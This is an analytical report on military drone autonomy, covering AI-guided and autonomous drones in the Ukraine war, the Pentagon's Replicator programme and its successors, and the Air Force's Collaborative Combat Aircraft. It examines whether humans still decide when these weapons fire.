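In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Bondar said the goal for 2025 was about half, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025). Ukraine was far from that goal by mid-2025, when the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side was using AI drones on a large scale.

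Use then grew quickly. The ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January and that Ukrainian units were using more than 70 AI and computer vision systems to hit targets. It didn't say how many strikes there had been, so the increase may have started from a small number. According to RSIS (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, Ukraine began using AI-guided drones with ranges of 30 to 200 kilometres on a large scale in late 2025. Ukraine uses these drones, including the American-developed Hornet, against Russian supply lines.

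All mass-produced versions of Russia's Molniya drone have basic target lock, according to Bondar's 2026 study. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each, against an estimated $50,000 for the Lancet, an older and more sophisticated Russian attack drone. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. Ukraine's General Staff counted 7,947 launches of the two types in the week from 29 October to 4 November 2026, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces neutralized nearly 91% of Russian "Molniya" and "Lancet" drones*. That is roughly 13 times the weekly rate in September 2025, although the two counts may not have used the same method.

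The General Staff said that Ukrainian forces stopped 7,225 of those drones. Even if the other 722 all hit something, Russia needed 11 launches per hit, while the 70–80 percent rate implies one or two. The General Staff may well have overstated the number stopped, and Bondar's interviewees were describing different drones. Still, a target lock protects only against jamming, so defenders can shoot the drone down before or after it locks on. The high hit rates probably apply to drones that have already got close enough to lock on.

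### A cable instead of more autonomy

Both armies also use drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands and the video. The drone needs no radio signal, so jamming does not affect it. The pilot watches the target until impact and can turn the drone away at the last moment, unlike a pilot whose drone has locked on and lost its link.

The cable makes the drone heavier, so it can carry less explosive and stay in the air for less time, but engineers have extended its range. Ukraine's first fibre-optic drones reached 5 to 10 kilometres, and more than 15 makers later tested theirs on a route of over 20 kilometres with obstacles, according to The Odessa Journal's *Ukraine conducts first large-scale FPV drone test over fiber optics*. The head of Brave1 said the military urgently wanted large numbers of fibre-optic drones.

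The demand for cables is evidence against the idea that jamming inevitably pushes armies towards autonomy. Soldiers wanted whatever would get through, and cables did so while keeping a person in control for the whole flight. Soldiers don't seem to have chosen cables for ethical reasons, and they would probably abandon them just as readily for something better.

Ukraine cannot yet use cables to control the drones it sends 100 or 200 kilometres behind the front. The Hornet communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, but a sharp turn or steep dive can make its antenna lose the satellites. According to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, this makes target lock especially useful in the last few metres. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range attack drone, told Bondar that the final approach was largely manual even in attacks on targets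 more than 1,250 kilometres away. Officials would not tell her how the operators kept contact.

### Drones that search for their own targets

A drone that has locked on only has to follow an object, whereas a drone that searches has to decide whether an object is a target. In an intermediate case that an expert describes in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026), an operator can guide a drone to the target's area, and the drone searches for and identifies the target if contact is lost. A person has chosen the target in that case if the operator picked out a particular vehicle, but not if the drone was left to accept any military truck.

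It is hard to tell whether the operator or the drone chooses the target in Ukraine's long-range strikes. The defence ministry said in June 2026 that AI helped these drones to identify targets in the last phase of flight, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). Another of UNN's experts saw signs that AI was selecting and recognising targets in practically every video of strikes on Russian logistics far behind the front. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for Ukraine's 413th Regiment, disagrees. El HuffPost reported in August that he said people remain significantly involved in all the systems now in use, especially in choosing the target. Videos can't resolve this, because a drone that finds a truck by itself looks much the same as one that follows a truck its operator marked.

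Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airbases, as Ukraine describes it, is a clearer case of drones finding targets that people had chosen. Officials said some drones continued with the help of AI after losing their signal. Even if this is true, the planners had decided to attack the aircraft before the drones took off.

The strongest evidence of a drone choosing its own targets concerns Russia's V2U, which can fly about 40 to 60 kilometres. In March 2025, Bondar said "killer robots" were not yet in use in Ukraine, according to Nover's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. By April 2026, she thought Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

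Ukrainian specialists who examined V2Us from June and July 2025 found modems that could have connected the drones to an operator. They found no communications equipment in those from October and November, only an onboard computer powerful enough to search for and identify targets. People had also observed groups of six or seven V2Us flying in formation. If air defences shot one down, the others took evasive action and regrouped.

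The missing modem proves only that nobody could redirect the drone or call it off after launch. A drone without a link could fly to coordinates that a planner had chosen, as other long-range weapons do. The claim that the V2U selects targets also depends on analysis of its software and reports of its behavior, much of which come from Ukrainian specialists and intelligence. They have good access to captured drones but are also a party to the war.

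In one of those reports, seven V2Us left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled it and then attacked. Bondar treats the attack as autonomous, which is plausible because the software reportedly responds to contrast, shape and movement and would not distinguish civilians. But Ukrainian specialists were still finding modems in V2Us a month or two later, so an operator might have redirected the group. If nobody did, the incident is one of the best documented cases of autonomous weapons endangering civilians.

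The evidence for other Russian claims is weaker. The Lancet's manufacturer says that newer versions recognise targets and steer themselves accurately in the final approach, and an operator has described switching on an AI aid that completes the attack. But Ukrainian specialists who studied one of the manufacturer's showcase strikes told Bondar that the drone moved as if a person was flying it. Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, had promoted drone swarms since 2021, but neither public evidence nor Ukrainian soldiers confirmed that it had fielded any.

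Russia has also put machine vision into some of its Geran long-range drones. In late September 2026 a jet-powered drone hit a locomotive in the Odesa region and killed two railway workers, according to Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*. A Ukrainian air force colonel said the newer Gerans could recognise and follow targets, but this doesn't show whether the drone found the locomotive by itself or an operator selected it. Rob Lee, an American analyst of the Russian military, said automatic target recognition still made a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026).

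These errors are a practical reason to keep a person choosing the target, since a wrong choice wastes the drone. One of UNN's experts also warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own might go wrong on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians.

### What Ukrainian officials say about the decision

Ukraine's official position is that a person decides whether to strike. The ministry repeated this when it announced the 2026 trial, saying that AI makes strikes more effective but "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". It holds the same position on air defence, where Work had been willing to let machines fire. In June the ministry promoted an interceptor drone that automates 95 percent of the process of shooting down a Russian attack drone, but the operator still selects the target, according to UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*.

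The ministry has an incentive to say this because Ukraine depends on allied governments that answer to voters. But soldiers such as Zhluktenko describe their use of the drones in much the same way.

Ukraine's long-term aim is to take its soldiers out of combat, because Russia has many more soldiers. Bondar found wide agreement on this aim among officers and manufacturers, who expected machines to do everything except decide to attack. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones that people operated remotely. People can therefore leave the battlefield and still make the decision to attack, unless the enemy can break the radio link.

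Not everyone expects people to keep making the decision to attack. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, predicted in Euromaidan Press that by 2027 "human involvement will be fully or partially removed" from decisions about attacking targets. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky warned AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. Neither man was announcing that Ukraine would give up human approval. But Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, so it might be able to do so without changing a law.

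### What the war can prove about the American limit

So far, the war mostly supports the view that the most common form of autonomy is compatible with a rule that people must choose the targets. Under intense jamming, both sides adopted target lock far more widely than drones that search for targets on their own, and Ukraine invested in cables that keep the pilot in control until impact. The main exception is the V2U, from which Russia removed both the radio link and the human choice of target, if Bondar is right.

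This supports the limit less than it seems to, because Ukraine has given up little by keeping to it. Target lock solves most of the problem that jamming creates, and software that searches for targets still makes too many mistakes to be an obvious improvement. The limit will face a real test when a drone can reliably find trucks on a road 150 kilometres behind the front and its operator can't keep a connection. A military that insisted on a person marking each truck would then miss trucks it could have hit. It's already hardest to tell who chose the target in this kind of strike.

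Ukraine was never bound by the centaur doctrine or Directive 3000.09, so its conduct can't show that either restrained anyone. If anything, it weakens the case for crediting the doctrine with human control of American weapons. Ukrainian soldiers kept choosing the targets even though no American policy required it, apparently because this worked better, and American forces might have done the same without Work's speeches.

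The war disproves the claim that jamming forces a military to let machines select their targets. Both armies have used large numbers of weapons that can reach a target a person picked despite jamming, which weakens any Pentagon argument that a broken link requires more autonomy than that. But Ukraine is fighting for its survival with too few soldiers and little money. The United States can afford better communications and longer-range missiles, and it could also build drones that search for their own targets sooner than Ukraine does, since the war has already prompted it to buy cheap drones in large numbers.

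## Did Replicator and its successors buy systems beyond the doctrine's limits?

In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to buy thousands of cheap drones, partly because it had watched Ukraine fight with them. The official description of the programme, Replicator, included the word "autonomous", so it looked like the purchase most likely to break Robert Work's promise that people would make every offensive decision to kill. Purchases of the drones that officials have named don't appear to have broken it. However, several of the strike weapons are secret, and the software that would strain the promise most was still in testing when the programme's deadline passed.

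### What Replicator promised and what arrived

Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who had signed the revised Directive 3000.09 seven months earlier, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023. She wanted "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems, meaning ones cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them, in the air, at sea and elsewhere within 18 to 24 months, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023). The systems were meant to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops, and to make an enemy spend an expensive interceptor on each cheap target.

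Supporters thought a program like Replicator was overdue. *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change*, congressional testimony published by CNAS in 2023, called it necessary to reverse a decades-long "death spiral" in which weapons cost more and the military bought fewer of them. *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history by Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, allows that the Navy may have been wise to give up its armed carrier drone for a tanker, but describes uncrewed aircraft as victims of cultural resistance in every service.

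The best public figure for deliveries comes from T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed the first phase, Replicator 1, until the early summer of 2025. Speaking that August at an event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), he said that hundreds of drones had reached the forces by the time he left, and that thousands more were on contract and still in production. Even if "hundreds" meant 999 and the goal of "multiple thousands" meant only 2,000, Replicator had delivered less than half of its goal two months before the deadline.

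Other accounts also put the number in the hundreds, but they may not be independent. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) attributes the figure to a former defence official and links to the same Brookings event. The Washington Times (2025) also reported hundreds and noted that the exact number is classified. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that when the deadline came, the Pentagon would not say what it had fielded. Hicks maintains that the programme was on track when she left office in January 2025, but she and Sherman say they don't know whether it met the goal afterwards.

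### Which systems it bought, and who picks their targets

The Pentagon confirmed only some of the systems it chose for Replicator. Most of those it named appear in its 2024 press release on the second batch, *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous*.

| System | Job | Who picks the target |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | Loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has something to dive on | An operator watching its video |
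| Altius-600 | Loitering munition for the Marines | An operator makes the final call, according to its maker |
| Ghost-X and C-100 | Scouting for Army infantry and armour companies | Does not attack in this role |
| Enterprise Test Vehicle | Cheaper long-range strike; four firms built prototypes | Not public |
| Dive-LD (reportedly chosen) | Uncrewed undersea vehicle | Not known to be armed |
| DroneHunter F700 (reportedly chosen) | Stops small enemy drones | Attacks only other drones |
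| Uncrewed boats and low-cost strike weapons | Mostly classified | Not public |

The word "autonomous" evidently had a broader meaning in Replicator's description than in Directive 3000.09. A Ghost-X can fly a route by itself and send back pictures, but it isn't an autonomous weapon, because it doesn't engage targets. The DroneHunter belongs to Replicator 2, which Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin started in September 2024 to protect bases from small drones. Work was always willing to automate defence against incoming machines.

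Of the named weapons, the Altius comes closest to the doctrine's limit, because it can search for targets on its own and is semi-autonomous only if its users approve each engagement. The Marines bought it for "expanded experimentation", during which they may decide how much of that ability to use.

The classified strike weapons matter more to the answer than anything in the table. A cheap missile that flies several hundred miles to a ship or a launcher will often be out of contact when it arrives. Hicks had asked for systems that would keep working when bandwidth was "limited, intermittent, degraded, or denied", as quoted in The War Zone's *Replicator Is DOD’s Big Play To Build Thousands Of Autonomous Weapons*. A weapon can meet that requirement by flying to coordinates that a planner chose or by finding a target itself, and outsiders can't tell which kind the Pentagon bought.

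### What the software changes for the operator

Aditi Kumar, who helped run Replicator from the Defense Innovation Unit, said at Brookings that the team first thought mainly about hardware, then realised that thousands of separate drones would be of little use to a commander who had to direct them all. The second batch therefore included what the Pentagon called "integrated enablers", meaning software and communications that let drones from different makers share information and act together despite jamming. In November 2024 the Pentagon picked seven companies to supply these enablers and said the technology could coordinate "hundreds or thousands" of drones.

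Such software lets one person give a group of drones a task and decides which drone goes where, so nobody has to fly or watch each one.

Human approval of each target becomes a bottleneck as the number of drones grows. Suppose each drone in a group of 30 finds one target, and one operator needs 20 seconds to review each target. Approving them all takes 10 minutes. With 300 drones it takes 100 minutes, by which time many of the targets will have moved and many of the drones will have run out of power. The military can approve targets in groups, let the software choose, or add operators, which uses up the personnel that drones were supposed to save.

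The directive allows the second option without senior review, as long as the group is specific. If an operator selects a flotilla of landing ships and the software sends a drone at each ship, the drones are semi-autonomous. If the operator marks a stretch of water and tells the drones to attack any landing ship that enters it, they are autonomous weapons, and senior officials must approve them. Both cases could use the same drones and most of the same code.

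American planners have a use for the second kind. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, has talked of turning the Taiwan Strait into a "hellscape" of drones if China tried to invade, though he also warned against expecting short-range drones to do everything in so large a theatre. In such a battle, a commander might well prefer to mark an area rather than individual ships, because the radio links that carry pictures of the ships would be under attack.

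David Berger, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, thinks the military should already be looking beyond the centaur. He told the Brookings audience that teams of people and uncrewed vehicles were "a step towards something else", in which groups of air and sea robots would work together. He said nobody had worked out where the person fits. This is the clearest statement by a senior American officer that the centaur was a stage, but Berger had retired two years earlier and was describing what the services should think about, not what they had bought.

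The software lagged behind the plans. Kumar said that controlling drones together became sharply harder above about 30, and that the department still had to work through the problem. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had struggled to find software that could control large numbers of drones from different companies while they searched for a target and possibly struck it. So the Pentagon had probably not yet had to decide, outside tests, whether a swarm should choose its own targets.

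### What officials said about the directive

Within days of the launch, Hicks said, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force, full stop," according to MeriTalk, and called the department's policy on autonomous weapons clear and well established. Defence Connect's *US officials detail ‘Replicator’ plan for attritable autonomous systems* reported that she had said at the launch that the new systems would "empower our warfighters, not overpower or undercut their abilities", which is consistent with Work's position in 2015.

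But Hicks promised less than Work had. Work had said that a human would make the decision whenever the force was offensive, while Hicks said only that a human would be responsible. Her wording describes the directive more accurately, which is presumably why she used it. A commander who sends out a drone to search for its own targets is responsible for what it hits, so Replicator could have bought fully autonomous attack drones without contradicting anything Hicks had said about it.

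Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, and 13 other organisations asked the Pentagon in the *ADA2 Killer Robots Letter* to oppose autonomous weapons altogether, or at least to make clear that Replicator would not use them. Hicks's public assurances did not go that far. In November 2023 a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under formal assessment, according to *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023). Experts told the news agency that faster data processing and communication between machines would inevitably leave people in supervisory roles.

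Allen was more relaxed in 2025. He expected software to take over narrow jobs, such as steering a small drone into the track of a tank, where the armour is weak, but pointed out that the policy on human judgment would still apply. He also thought that current AI does badly in situations unlike its training data, which are common in war, so the decision to send a drone after a tank would matter more as the machine did more of the killing. This is a good argument for having a person decide whether to launch an attack, but a weaker one for having a person control the final strike.

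No Replicator system is publicly known to have gone through senior review. The systems that have been named probably didn't need it, because either operators choose their targets or the systems don't attack people or crewed equipment. In January 2026, two and a half years after Replicator's launch, the Congressional Research Service still listed consistency with the directive among the questions Congress might want to examine.

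The programme's team knew about the directive. Michael Horowitz, whose office had just revised it, advised Hicks's team on whether the goal was technically possible, and Hicks and Sherman call his input especially influential. He may have steered the team towards systems that would raise no problems under the directive, or he may have expected its clearer procedure to handle any that did. Either way, the directive shaped the choice, and Work's speeches can't explain his involvement.

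Replicator's way of buying may weaken the review less visibly. When a company develops a drone with its own money, it brings the Pentagon a nearly finished product, so the first of the two approvals may come late, when refusal is most expensive. A software update after delivery could also let a drone that once needed an operator to pick targets do so itself. The 2023 rules would then require a review, but the drone would look the same from outside.

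### What slowed the programme

The people who ran Replicator and the journalists who investigated it named many obstacles. A rule about human control was not among them.

Replicator's money came late. Hicks planned to spend about $1 billion over two years and had promised not to ask for new funds in fiscal 2024. About half would come from existing budget lines or money moved between them, and the Pentagon would request the other half in its 2025 budget. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and passed no regular one for 2025. In early 2024 the Pentagon asked to shift $300 million to the first batch. Congress instead took money from the same sources and appropriated it afresh, publicly acknowledging more than $200 million. The $300 million and $200 million cited in many accounts of Replicator's funding may therefore overlap.

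The total was less of a problem than the timing. Kumar put the price of an American drone of the relevant kind at $150,000 to $200,000, against a target of $10,000 to $50,000. At Kumar's prices, $1 billion would buy roughly 5,000 to 6,700 drones, enough to meet the goal, but some of the money went to software and boats, which would have cut the number considerably.

**Factories were not ready for mass production.** Kumar recalled that Switchblades had been produced in single digits, and some newer firms did not reach large-scale production within two years. Allen added that suppliers depend on battery minerals processed almost exclusively in China and Malaysia. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, had warned Congress in October 2023 that the normal buying system could not move as fast as Hicks wanted.

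Several of the chosen systems failed repeatedly in tests, and some were too expensive or too slow to make in the quantities needed, according to Wall Street Journal findings summarised in DroneXL's *Pentagon AI Drone Program Faces Major Setbacks* (2025).

**The software needed data that the services kept separately.** Allen's team spent about six months combining it before developers could start on the autonomy.

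Allen also described service preferences similar to those that had held back the Third Offset. He said large numbers of drones are good at denying an area to an enemy, but almost nobody in the American forces sees that as their main job. They want superiority, which requires ships and fighters. Berger made the related point that the war in Ukraine is only one of several kinds the United States has to prepare for.

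Congress and the Pentagon's inspector general had published little about this. In July 2024 the inspector general announced an investigation into whether the chosen systems suited the Pacific, and it was still under way in January 2026. At that point the Congressional Research Service still described a Government Accountability Office review as something lawmakers could order.

Money was no longer the main difficulty after Congress passed a large spending package in July 2025. The package included $500 million for attritable autonomous systems, and Hicks and Sherman estimate that $4 billion to $8 billion of it went to expanding the kinds of weapons Replicator had started with.

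### From Replicator to a copy of Iran's drone

In late summer 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator 1 to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command, hoping to speed it up before 2027, which many American planners treat as a deadline for being ready to defend Taiwan. The counter-drone phase went to a separate task force. Paparo said in December 2025 that Replicator was "very much alive" and that his forces were exercising with it in secret.

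The United States developed LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone, by reverse-engineering the Shahed, the long-range Iranian drone that Russia has used in huge numbers against Ukrainian cities. At Brookings, Kumar welcomed the administration's decision to declassify the programme. By late November 2025 a squadron of LUCAS drones was at a base in the Middle East. American forces later used low-cost attack drones in the 2026 war with Iran.

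This was the first large test of cheap American attack drones, but it provides little evidence about human control. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates that someone entered before launch. If LUCAS works the same way, jamming its link to the operator would not matter, and a person would have chosen the building or launcher it hit. Such a drone can't follow a moving target. Russia has dealt with that by adding machine vision to some of its Gerans, which began as Shaheds, and American engineers could presumably do the same.

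### An Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 that he would create a military command for autonomous and robotic weapons, led by a four-star officer. "Today we need both quality and quantity," he said, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A team called Project Agincourt is to design the command.

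The command doesn't exist yet. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, explains that the president can create a combatant command on his own authority if he notifies Congress. The Senate must confirm its commander, and the special powers over budgets and buying that Hegseth wants may need a new law. Senators had already drafted a proposal for a similar command with more limited buying powers. In the meantime, Project Agincourt's office can recommend how the services divide their drone money and test a faster way to buy drones, but the services keep most of the funds.

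Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set out a timetable in a 30 November memo that Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon would discuss the new powers with Congress by the end of December, send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January, and start the command's operations by 1 October 2027. If Congress did not pass a law, they wrote, the secretary could delegate his existing powers. None of the milestones Vincent reported concerns senior review or how much a person must decide.

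### How far the language has moved since 2015

The command's approved mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to deliver combat power "while winning the cost exchange". In this mission statement, the advantage comes from making many weapons cheaply and adapting them quickly, whereas in Work's 2015 version of the doctrine it came from the person in the team. The statement contains nothing about teaming or human judgment.

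This is limited evidence, because a mission statement tells a headquarters what to do and seldom repeats department-wide rules. The directive was still in force, although the White House had ordered a review of it. Army guidance issued the day after Hegseth's speech still listed "manned-unmanned teaming" among the things to field by fiscal 2028. The command's name also suggests more autonomy than its mission does, because "unmanned" includes drones that a soldier flies by hand from takeoff to impact.

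And since talk of centaurs had left almost no trace in weapons programmes, its absence can't be strong evidence that a restraint has gone.

The change in reasoning may matter more than the change in words. The belief that people are the American advantage is a reason to keep them in the team even when that costs more, but under a policy of winning the cost exchange, operators are part of the cost. The Congressional Research Service asked how many people it would take to operate thousands of drones, and the obvious way to reduce that number is to have each person decide less.

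### Replicator and the four tests

The public record contains no case of officials refusing or redesigning a Replicator system to keep a person in control. Hicks did send some of the first nominations back for more development and analysis, and some of those returned in the second batch. She and Sherman don't say what was wrong with them, and since there were many possible obstacles, there is no reason to assume the problem was autonomy.

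The Altius is the best candidate for a system whose performance was reduced by a requirement. If it can hunt in groups and the Marines make it wait for an operator, they give up speed and accept that jamming may stop some attacks. But the evidence for the restriction is what Anduril's chief executive said in 2023, before Replicator chose the drone, and a service still experimenting would want an operator watching anyway.

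Replicator does not show whether a limit on autonomy would last under pressure, because its drones were meant for a war with China that has not happened. In the war with Iran, the United States could send attack drones at fixed targets that people had picked, so a rule requiring people to pick the targets would have ruled out few of those drones.

No American swarm is known to choose its own targets, and practical problems are enough to explain why. The software could not yet do it, and the Pentagon was still struggling to get the drones. If the doctrine had been holding autonomy back, somebody in the programme would probably have complained about it. Allen left one Army brigade with what he called a laundry list of repairs, which its staff took about an hour to go through, and the problems he chose to mention in public were batteries, data and the price of chips.

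## Do Collaborative Combat Aircraft leave the decision to fire with the pilot?

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force wants to send into battle with its crewed fighters. They come closer than any other American weapon to the centaur Robert Work described in his speeches, with a pilot in charge and machines doing much of the flying and fighting. The Air Force says a person will always decide whether a CCA fires, which is more than Directive 3000.09 requires. But the Air Force has not explained what that person must see or do at the moment of launch. A pilot directing several aircraft while flying another may have only seconds for each decision.

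### The programme in late 2026

In April 2024 the Air Force hired two companies to build and test prototypes. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper drone, built the YFQ-42A, which first flew in August 2025. Anduril's YFQ-44A first flew that October. Air combat will be the main job of both aircraft, according to *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026). They should also extend a fighter's sensor range and take on some of the risk to its pilot.

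The Air Force ordered the FQ-42A and FQ-44A into production on 17 June 2026 and dropped the "Y", which marks a prototype, from their designations. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gave the plan as more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. In September the service set a target of at least 500 by 2032, which Trevithick's *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026) called a step up from the service's recent plans. The service also named the FQ-42A the Vengeance and the FQ-44A the Fury.

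The price of a CCA is classified. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter purchases, said it met or beat the goal of a third of the cost of an F-35, or less than roughly $30 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. At $30 million each, 1,000 aircraft would cost $30 billion before weapons, software licences and upkeep. For fiscal 2027 the Air Force asked for $996.5 million to buy CCA and $1.37 billion to keep developing them, according to *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026) on the investors' site Primary Ignition. Together, these requests for one year are more than twice what Replicator was meant to spend in two.

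Testing has gone quickly, with one serious accident. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff in California in April 2026, and General Atomics stopped flying the type for about six weeks. The YFQ-44A began carrying a dummy AIM-120 missile in February and fired a live one over the Mojave Desert on 15 July. The target was "digital" rather than a physical object. Turkey and Australia had each already fired a missile from a similar drone at a real flying target in December 2025.

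Control from a fighter's cockpit came after the missile shot. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit* that an F-22 pilot used a tablet in October 2025 to direct an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone standing in for a CCA. An F-22 pilot first controlled a YFQ-44A in early October 2026, according to D'Urso (2026) in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*.

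### Software that flies and software that fights

A CCA needs two kinds of software. Flight software keeps the aircraft stable, takes off, lands and holds a course. Mission autonomy software turns an order such as "search over there" into manoeuvres and decides how to use the sensors. UA.News' *F-22 pilot controlled YFQ-44A drone in flight* describes the October demonstration, in which the pilot gave high-level commands and the onboard software interpreted them and carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

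The April crash probably involved the flight software, since General Atomics fixed software before flying again. A crash on takeoff endangers people near the runway, but mission autonomy raises harder questions about human control.

The Air Force buys the aircraft and their mission software separately. Six companies may compete to supply the software. Anduril, Shield AI and RTX Collins Aerospace won the first round of funding, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. All of the companies must follow a government-owned design standard so that the Air Force can move their software from one type of aircraft to another.

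As with Replicator's drones, an update could therefore give a CCA an autonomous mode without visibly changing the aircraft. A CCA that starts as semi-autonomous has no senior approval to revisit, so someone would have to notice the change and reclassify the aircraft.

The contracts also tie part of the Air Force's payments to pilots' feedback and combat performance. This could reward software that interrupts pilots less often. It could just as easily reward caution, because pilots who fly in front of armed drones would give poor feedback on software that shoots at the wrong aircraft.

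### From detection to launch

When the U.S. Air Force announced the July shot in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, it called human oversight a foundational principle and said, "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons." It said the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator", who keeps command of the aircraft at all times.

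Mark Shushnar, who runs Anduril's work on autonomous aircraft, described the same shot step by step. Anduril's Lattice software took in a target track, meaning a running estimate of where the target was and where it was heading. An operator then told the YFQ-44A to engage, and the aircraft fired. Put together with how an AIM-120 works, these accounts give the following picture:

| Step | What the machine does | What the person does | Reserved for a person? |
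|---|---|---|---|
| Find and track | Combines sensor data into a track | May watch | No |
| Identify as hostile | May suggest an identity | Not made public | Not stated |
| Order the attack | Waits | Tells the CCA to engage the target | Yes |
| Prepare the shot | Runs the firing sequence within set parameters | Can call it off while the link works | No |
| Release the missile | Fires | Decides on release, perhaps through the earlier order | Yes |
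| Steer to the target | Missile homes in with its own radar | Nothing, near the end | No |

Officials have not said whether a pilot who orders a CCA to attack must separately approve the weapon's release. Suppose a pilot marks an enemy fighter and the CCA needs 40 seconds to reach a good firing position. In that time the enemy may turn for home, or a friendly aircraft may cross the missile's path. If the pilot must consent again just before launch, the pilot has a second chance to notice. If the first order is enough, the CCA fires unless the pilot intervenes. In both cases, the Air Force could truthfully say that a person had decided.

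General Dale White, who oversees the Air Force's most important weapons programmes, said the tests showed that CCA could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". His description makes it harder to tell whether CCA are semi-autonomous or autonomous weapons under the directive. They are semi-autonomous if the parameters limit how they attack an aircraft the pilot has picked. They are autonomous, and need senior review, if the parameters set an area of sky and a rule about what to shoot there, like the settings on the knobs that Work and Paul Kaminski imagined.

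The first reading is more likely, because the Air Force calls CCA "semi-autonomous" and rules out letting them use weapons autonomously. But the wording leaves room for the second, and an official who meant to define the pilot's role strictly would probably have mentioned targets instead of parameters.

The promise also refers to an "operator", who need not be the pilot of a nearby fighter. An F-22 first controlled a YFQ-44A almost three months after the missile test, and the combat tasks were simulated. By October 2026, no public demonstration had shown a pilot in a cockpit ordering a CCA to fire a real missile.

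### What Air Force leaders have said

Helfrich told reporters that CCA were "our first instance of taking human-machine teaming into the aviation world", though the Army's Apache crews were already working with Gray Eagle drones when Work gave his speech. "Human-machine teaming" was the centaur doctrine's official name, and Helfrich was still using it for a programme worth billions eight years after the name "Third Offset" fell out of use.

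Frank Kendall, who started the programme and was Air Force secretary from 2021 until January 2025, doubted that a strict limit would last. He told the New York Times in November 2023 that whether people made individual decisions was "the difference between winning and losing". He did not think opponents would accept such a restriction, and he expected them to gain a huge advantage if the United States did.

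In May 2024 Kendall rode in an F-16 that artificial intelligence was flying in a mock dogfight. He told the Associated Press afterwards that he would trust the technology to decide whether to launch weapons, but that there would always be human oversight when weapons were used. The two statements are compatible if oversight means only that a person is on the loop, but they conflict with the July 2026 limit, which reserves the decision to fire for a person.

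Work had feared the same of rivals but still thought that people in the team would help Americans win, while Kendall concluded that Americans could not wait for a person every time. Kendall's argument depends on how harmful the wait is compared with a wrong shot. Two jets flying at each other, each at 300 metres a second, get 9 kilometres closer in 15 seconds, so a pilot's hesitation can let the enemy fire first. Jamming may also stop a pilot from answering.

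But some features of air combat weaken his case. The pilot may be much nearer to the CCA than a ground-based drone crew would be, and signals are harder to jam over short distances. Long-range missile fights also leave more time to decide than dogfights do. And the sky near a CCA will often contain crewed American aircraft, so mistakes are unusually dangerous for the side that makes them.

### How many aircraft can one pilot supervise?

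Suppose that each CCA presents the pilot with a decision every *T* seconds and that the pilot needs *d* seconds to judge it. With *n* aircraft, these decisions take up *nd/T* of the pilot's time, so the pilot can handle at most *T/d* aircraft. If a decision comes every 60 seconds and takes 15 seconds, the limit is four aircraft, which leaves the pilot no time to fly their own.

Four is too high even for someone with nothing else to do, because decisions don't arrive at regular intervals. When two arrive together, one has to wait. If they arrive at random, the average wait under standard queueing theory is *ρd/(2(1−ρ))* seconds, where *ρ* is the share of time already taken up.

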